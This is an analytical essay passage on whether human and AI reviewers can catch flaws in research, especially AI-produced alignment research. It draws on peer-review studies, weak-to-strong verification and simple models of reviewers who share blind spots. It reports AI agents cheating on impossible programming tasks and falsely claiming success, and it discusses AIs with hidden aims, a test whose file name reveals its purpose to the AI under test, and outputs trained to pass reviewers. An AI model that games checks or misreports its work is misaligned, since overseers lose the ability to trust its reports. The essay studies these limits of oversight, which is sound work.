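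GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and supporting evidence, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best-rated human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewer did, often because they lacked knowledge of a subfield's usual methods or failed to keep track of a long paper's contents.

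These ratings measure how good the criticisms were, but not how many serious flaws every reviewer missed, because there was no complete list of the papers' flaws to check against. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes less encouraging results from two experiments. In one, the effect on automated reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between changes that damaged a paper's soundness and superficial edits. In the other, automated review accepted ten of 37 papers by AI agents, and more than half of the accepted papers reportedly contained fabricated or unsupported claims. An AI reviewer can therefore criticize papers better than a hurried human reviewer and still be bad at deciding which ones to accept.

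### Is superhuman work harder to judge?

The human record may be too hopeful a guide, mainly because authors and reviewers usually have similar abilities. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that methods for aligning a superintelligence may depend on arguments that people cannot follow, in which case they could not identify any errors. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating alignment research, but in *Can we safely automate alignment research* he doubts that AI assistance could let average online workers evaluate new research in string theory.

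Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how well language models detect errors in solutions by weaker and stronger models. They had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Weak models often made obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

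Mistakes in strong models' solutions were harder to catch even for a more able judge, so GPT-4o was little more useful for judging them than Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were judging. On hard problems, 39% of their rejections of correct solutions involved a mistake in the judge's own working. People make a similar error when they reject a true discovery because it contradicts a mistaken belief.

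These models are far weaker than current ones, and the judges had no critic to help them. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped the judge in the two pairs of models with the largest skill gaps. Judging across a wide gap is therefore not hopeless, but the one-in-three detection rate from peer review is an unreliable guide to how well it will work.

Reviewers in the planted-error trials were also looking for familiar kinds of mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that AI agents will make mistakes that people would not. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden aims in a file called scheming_test.py, which could reveal its purpose to the AI taking the test. This mistake is trivial to fix, but a reviewer might never think to check the file name.

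AI agents also sometimes misrepresent their work. The same paper cites tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. The testers could easily recognise these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible. When a judge does not know that a task is impossible, human fraud is a closer comparison than honest error. Reviewers who read only the finished papers did not stop Schön or Stapel.

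Science can tolerate weak review partly because later work corrects mistakes. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Correction can be slow even in mathematics. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite the generalised quantum Stein's lemma, which researchers published in 2010 and used widely until someone found a gap in the proof thirteen years later.

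*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that there may be no such second chance in AI safety, because an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. The fraud cases suggest that finding it could take years. Stapel's fraud went undetected for at least seven years, while AI companies replace their models within months.

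The argument applies mainly to failures that nobody can undo. Developers get feedback from weaker systems, and according to the paper, misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. But people would still have to judge whether a method that worked on those systems will work on a much more capable one.

### Would more reviewers help?

An obvious response to weak reviewers is to use more of them. Suppose each has a one-in-three chance of finding a given flaw, which is close to the average rate that Schroter and colleagues measured. If the reviewers' misses are independent, the chance that at least one of eight finds the flaw is

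1 − (2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.96

Now suppose instead that reviewers share a blind spot. Each finds half of the flaws two thirds of the time and never finds the other half. The average reviewer still finds a third of the flaws, so a count of errors per reviewer would look the same. But the share that eight reviewers find between them is only

½ × (1 − (1/3)⁸) ≈ 0.50

Adding another eight hundred reviewers would not raise it, because none of them can see the remaining flaws.

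Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. In Litvak's test, every AI system missed the same seven of the 100 planted errors. If their misses had been independent, the expected number would have been about 0.015. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that a panel of nine AI judges can be worth about two independent votes. Voting on an answer differs from searching for a flaw, but if the finding roughly carries over, nine such reviewers would find the flaw about 56% of the time, compared with 97% if they were independent.

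Human reviewers seem to differ more than AI reviewers do. Kim and colleagues measured a 21% overlap between the criticisms of different AI reviewers, compared with 3% between those of different human reviewers. They had limited each AI to five criticisms per paper, which may have led the models to choose the same prominent issues. Still, a panel that includes people, models from several companies and formal checks should share fewer blind spots than nine similar models. Human reviewers share some too. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's flawed map-colouring proof for eleven years.

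### When training rewards passing review

Review improves the work, but the flaws that remain are increasingly ones that the reviewers cannot find. In the example with the blind spot, half of the flaws are visible and half are hidden. The first reviewer finds two thirds of the visible ones, and once people fix those, 75% of the remaining flaws are hidden. After a second reviewer, the figure is 90%.

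Training can make matters worse, because the producer learns what the reviewer will accept. Let *f* be the share of outputs that are flawed, *p* the share of flawed outputs that pass review, and *s* the share of sound outputs that pass. Then

flawed share of accepted outputs = f × p / (f × p + (1 − f) × s)

Suppose half of the outputs are flawed, and reviewers pass two thirds of the flawed ones and 90% of the sound ones. Review then lowers the flawed share from 50% of all outputs to 43% of those that pass. These pass rates are illustrative, not measured. A reviewer who finds only a third of a paper's errors may still reject the paper, as most of the BMJ's reviewers did.

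If training against the reviewer makes flawed outputs always pass, and nothing else changes, 53% of accepted outputs are flawed. That is worse than no review, because the reviewer now rejects only sound work. In this model, review reduces the share of flawed outputs only if they pass less often than sound ones.

Training may also improve the work. If it reduced the flawed share of outputs from 50% to 40% but made every remaining flaw undetectable, 43% of the accepted outputs would be flawed, the same share as before training. The outcome depends on whether training removes flaws faster than it hides them. In the disputed experiments by Wen's group, the models were no more accurate after training, but people accepted more wrong answers.

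A more able producer can also make fewer errors while making those that remain harder to catch. The judge in Zhou's experiment passed 32% of the weak model's wrong solutions and 83% of the stronger model's. Suppose that 90% of correct solutions pass and that half of each model's solutions are wrong. Wrong solutions then make up 26% of those accepted from the weak model and 48% of those accepted from the stronger one. But if only a fifth of the stronger model's solutions are wrong, its share falls to 19%. A judge can therefore become much worse at catching errors and still accept better work, provided the producer is improving at the task itself and not merely at persuasion.

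Hullman expects human researchers to adapt to automated review as well. If reviewers reward signs of quality that they can measure, such as a plan registered in advance, researchers will put more effort into those and less into what is harder to measure, such as good theory. Hullman thinks no AI reviewer can be immune to this. Hullman considers AI suited to basic checks for fake citations or missing materials, but a paper that passes them is not necessarily good science.

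### What each side should predict

Christiano is more hopeful than Wentworth about checking work. Neither has made forecasts for all the cases here, but their views imply different ones.

Where software can check the result, both sides should expect people to accept correct work far beyond their own ability, as they already do with Lean-checked proofs. Christiano's side should also expect people to catch most formal statements that do not mean what their writers intended, and to extend formal checking to more fields. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that researchers have already used Lean to formalize theories of how gases stick to surfaces. Wentworth's side should expect mistakes to concentrate in what the software cannot check, such as whether a theory's assumptions describe a real surface.

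For other work, the feedback comes later, for example when a replication fails or a new drug turns out not to work. Carlsmith, replying to a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, wrote that human evaluation has a "decent track record" in biology, physics and computer science, and that much alignment research seems comparable. On this view, judges with AI help should predict which AI findings will hold up at least about as well as SCORE's forecasters did for human findings, with an AUC of around 0.76. Wentworth's side should expect accuracy to fall as the AI moves further ahead of its judges, and more failures to appear only after approval. People can withdraw or repair much of this work when it fails, so even a low detection rate might be tolerable.

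The sides should disagree most about work with neither kind of check, such as an argument that a new AI is safe to release. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* identifies two especially difficult parts of judging such an argument. One is deciding how much laboratory tests reveal about what the AI would do when it could cause serious harm. The other is combining many pieces of evidence that may share a weakness.

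Suppose ten papers each conclude that an AI has no hidden aims, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if they all rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten conclusions are wrong if it is, that chance is at least 5%, more than 8,000 times higher. Reviewers who share the assumption could check every paper carefully and still miss the error.

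Christiano's side should expect critics to find the assumption, because noticing it takes less skill than building the whole argument. It should also expect critics to run out of serious objections if they search long enough. Wentworth's side should expect each more able critic to find flaws that earlier ones missed. In that case, critics might run out of objections only because they had reached the limit of their ability.

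The detection rates of AI reviewers do little to settle this. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls, the adequacy of experiments and questions of interpretation from their benchmark because these generally lack a clear ground truth. A safety argument depends heavily on all three. If everybody misses the same flaw in it, the argument will look sound to both sides, and they may discover the flaw only after the AI is in use.
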